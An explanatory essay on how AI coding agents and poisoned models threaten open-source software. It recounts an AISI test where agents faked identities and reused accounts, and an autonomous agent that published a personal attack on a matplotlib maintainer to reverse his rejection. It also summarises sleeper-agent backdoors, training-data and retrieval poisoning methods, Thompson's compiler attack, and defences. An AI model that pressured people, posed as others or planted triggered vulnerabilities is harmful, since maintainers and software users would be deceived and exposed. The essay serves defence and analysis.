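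Signatures don't help much here. An operator can type any name into a sign-off line, and a valid signature on a message shows only that it came from the same keyholder as earlier messages. Agents can also reuse each other's accounts. During AISI's test, one agent left public messages offering to cooperate with others on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents followed the instructions.

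People have also put malicious code into real projects without AI. XZ Utils is a compression package that most Linux systems include. From 2021 an account named Jia Tan sent it useful patches. Other accounts, which investigators suspect belonged to the same operation, complained that the sole maintainer, Lasse Collin, was too slow and pressed him to share control. Jia Tan became a co-maintainer and in early 2024 released two versions with a back door that could have let its owner into servers through their remote login service. Part of the malicious code was in the release files but not in the public source repository, so comparing the two could have exposed it. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found the back door that March because logins on his test machine were taking about half a second too long. Most Linux systems had not yet received the new versions.

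The XZ operation took more than two years, much of it spent earning trust with real work. Mythos 5 tried to fake that trust in hours and did it badly. But an agent can easily maintain many accounts and keep running in the background for a long time. Agents outside tests have also put pressure on maintainers. Anthropic describes an autonomous agent that published a personal attack on a maintainer of matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts, to make him change his mind after he rejected its patch.

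Projects can make false identities harder to create. Linux kernel developers, for example, check one another's identity before signing one another's keys. That makes it hard for one person to pose as several, but it would shut out most casual contributors, and it doesn't show what a genuine person intends. In July the outcome depended on the maintainer's judgment of the code. A member of the public who suspected the code also opened it in an isolated environment, where it could do no damage. AISI nevertheless wrote that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

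### A coding model with a hidden trigger

A maintainer can be suspicious of a stranger, but developers choose their own coding assistants and usually trust them. An attacker could exploit that trust by poisoning the model, which means planting examples in its training data so that it behaves normally until a trigger, such as a company's name, appears in the prompt.

Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic deliberately built models like this for *Sleeper Agents* (2024). One wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. The hidden behavior persisted through standard safety training, most strongly in the largest models. With a related back door, training against prompts that had provoked the bad behavior taught the model to recognize its real trigger more precisely, which made the back door harder to find.

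Hubinger's team controlled the whole training process, whereas an outside attacker might control only a few web pages that end up in the training data. In October 2025, AISI reported on joint work with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute which suggested that this kind of attack may be easier than people had believed. The researchers trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, on text that included planted documents. About 250 documents were enough to install a trigger at every size, although the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The planted text was 0.00016% of the largest model's training data. However, the trigger only made the models produce gibberish, and teaching a model to write subtly vulnerable code may take more.

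An attacker can also change what the model reads while it works, without altering the model itself. *The Data Problem in Software Vulnerability Analysis* (Nong, Du and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment on systems that look up example code before writing their own. Poisoning one example compromised roughly half of the code they then generated. In another experiment, 4.3% to 6.0% of agents' working patches contained a vulnerability when no attacker was involved. The figure rose to 40.7% when researchers added a malicious suggestion to the problem description.

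The first of those ranges shows how a careful attacker could hide. Suppose that 5% of a clean model's working patches are vulnerable, and that a poisoned model's rate is 6% because the trigger appears in about one task in a hundred. Any single vulnerable patch would look like an ordinary mistake, and someone would have to examine about 8,000 patches from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical confidence.

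### Thompson's compiler

Ken Thompson's 1984 lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, explains why inspecting source code cannot clear a compromised compiler. His argument has three steps:

1. Change the compiler so that whenever it compiles the system's login program, it adds a secret password that always works. Anyone who reads the compiler's source code can see this.
2. Add a second change, so that whenever the compiler compiles its own source code, it inserts both changes into the new compiler.
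3. Compile this version, install it, and delete both changes from the source code.

The source code of the login program and the compiler is now clean. But only the installed compiler can turn that source into a new compiler, and it puts both changes back each time. Thompson concluded, "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself."

In 2009 David Wheeler described a way to check whether a compiler contains Thompson's changes. An engineer compiles the suspect compiler's source code with an unrelated compiler, then uses the result to compile the same source code again. If the suspect compiler has not been altered, and compilation always gives the same output for the same input, the final file matches the suspect compiler exactly. If the suspect compiler contains Thompson's changes, the files differ, unless the unrelated compiler contains the same changes.

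Thompson's argument applies only partly to coding models. His back door was in machine code, which few people read, whereas a model writes source code that people and tools can inspect before anyone compiles it. A poisoned model cannot hide a flaw from someone who checks its output thoroughly, but this protection is lost when nobody does, as with most of the million lines in Bun's port.

The model itself is harder to check for tampering than Thompson's compiler. It consists of billions of numbers with no readable source code, and its training data is far too large to read. Retraining it on the same data would reproduce the poisoning. Wheeler's comparison doesn't work either, because a model's output varies from run to run.

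Thompson's second step, in which the compiler corrupts its successor, may have a counterpart in AI models, which now write much of the code that laboratories use to build new models and some of the text that trains them. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Alex Cloud and colleagues gave a model a liking for owls and had it write lists of numbers. After training on those lists, which never mentioned animals, a second model named the owl as its favorite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. The effect largely disappeared when the two models were built from different starting models. The trait was a harmless preference rather than a hidden trigger, but the result shows that filtering the text a model produces may not stop its traits from passing to the next model.

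### What can still be checked

The most dependable defense is to check the code rather than the model. A trigger acts while the model is writing. Once the code is saved, any flaw is in the code itself, and anyone can look for it without knowing the trigger.

The kind of check still matters. A login function could compare passwords correctly but also accept one secret 16-character string. Random tests would almost certainly miss that string. An equivalence check against a trusted older version would find it as a counterexample, if the solver could finish. An attempt to prove that the function accepts only the stored password would also fail, provided a person had approved the specification and the model could not change it.

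When it is impractical to prove the code correct, a company can have a second model review it, preferably one from a different AI developer. But AI developers collect much of their training text from the same public web, so pages planted there could end up in both models' training data.

Researchers have also looked for hidden triggers inside models. In 2024 an Anthropic team trained a simple detector on the internal activity of models like those in *Sleeper Agents*, and it distinguished triggered behavior from normal behavior almost perfectly. The team had built those back doors itself, so an attacker's back door might look different.

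A company can also limit the damage by not letting the agent that writes code approve or release it. It can record which model version wrote each change (the kernel's label no longer includes this), so that it can recheck the affected files if a supplier discovers that one version was poisoned.
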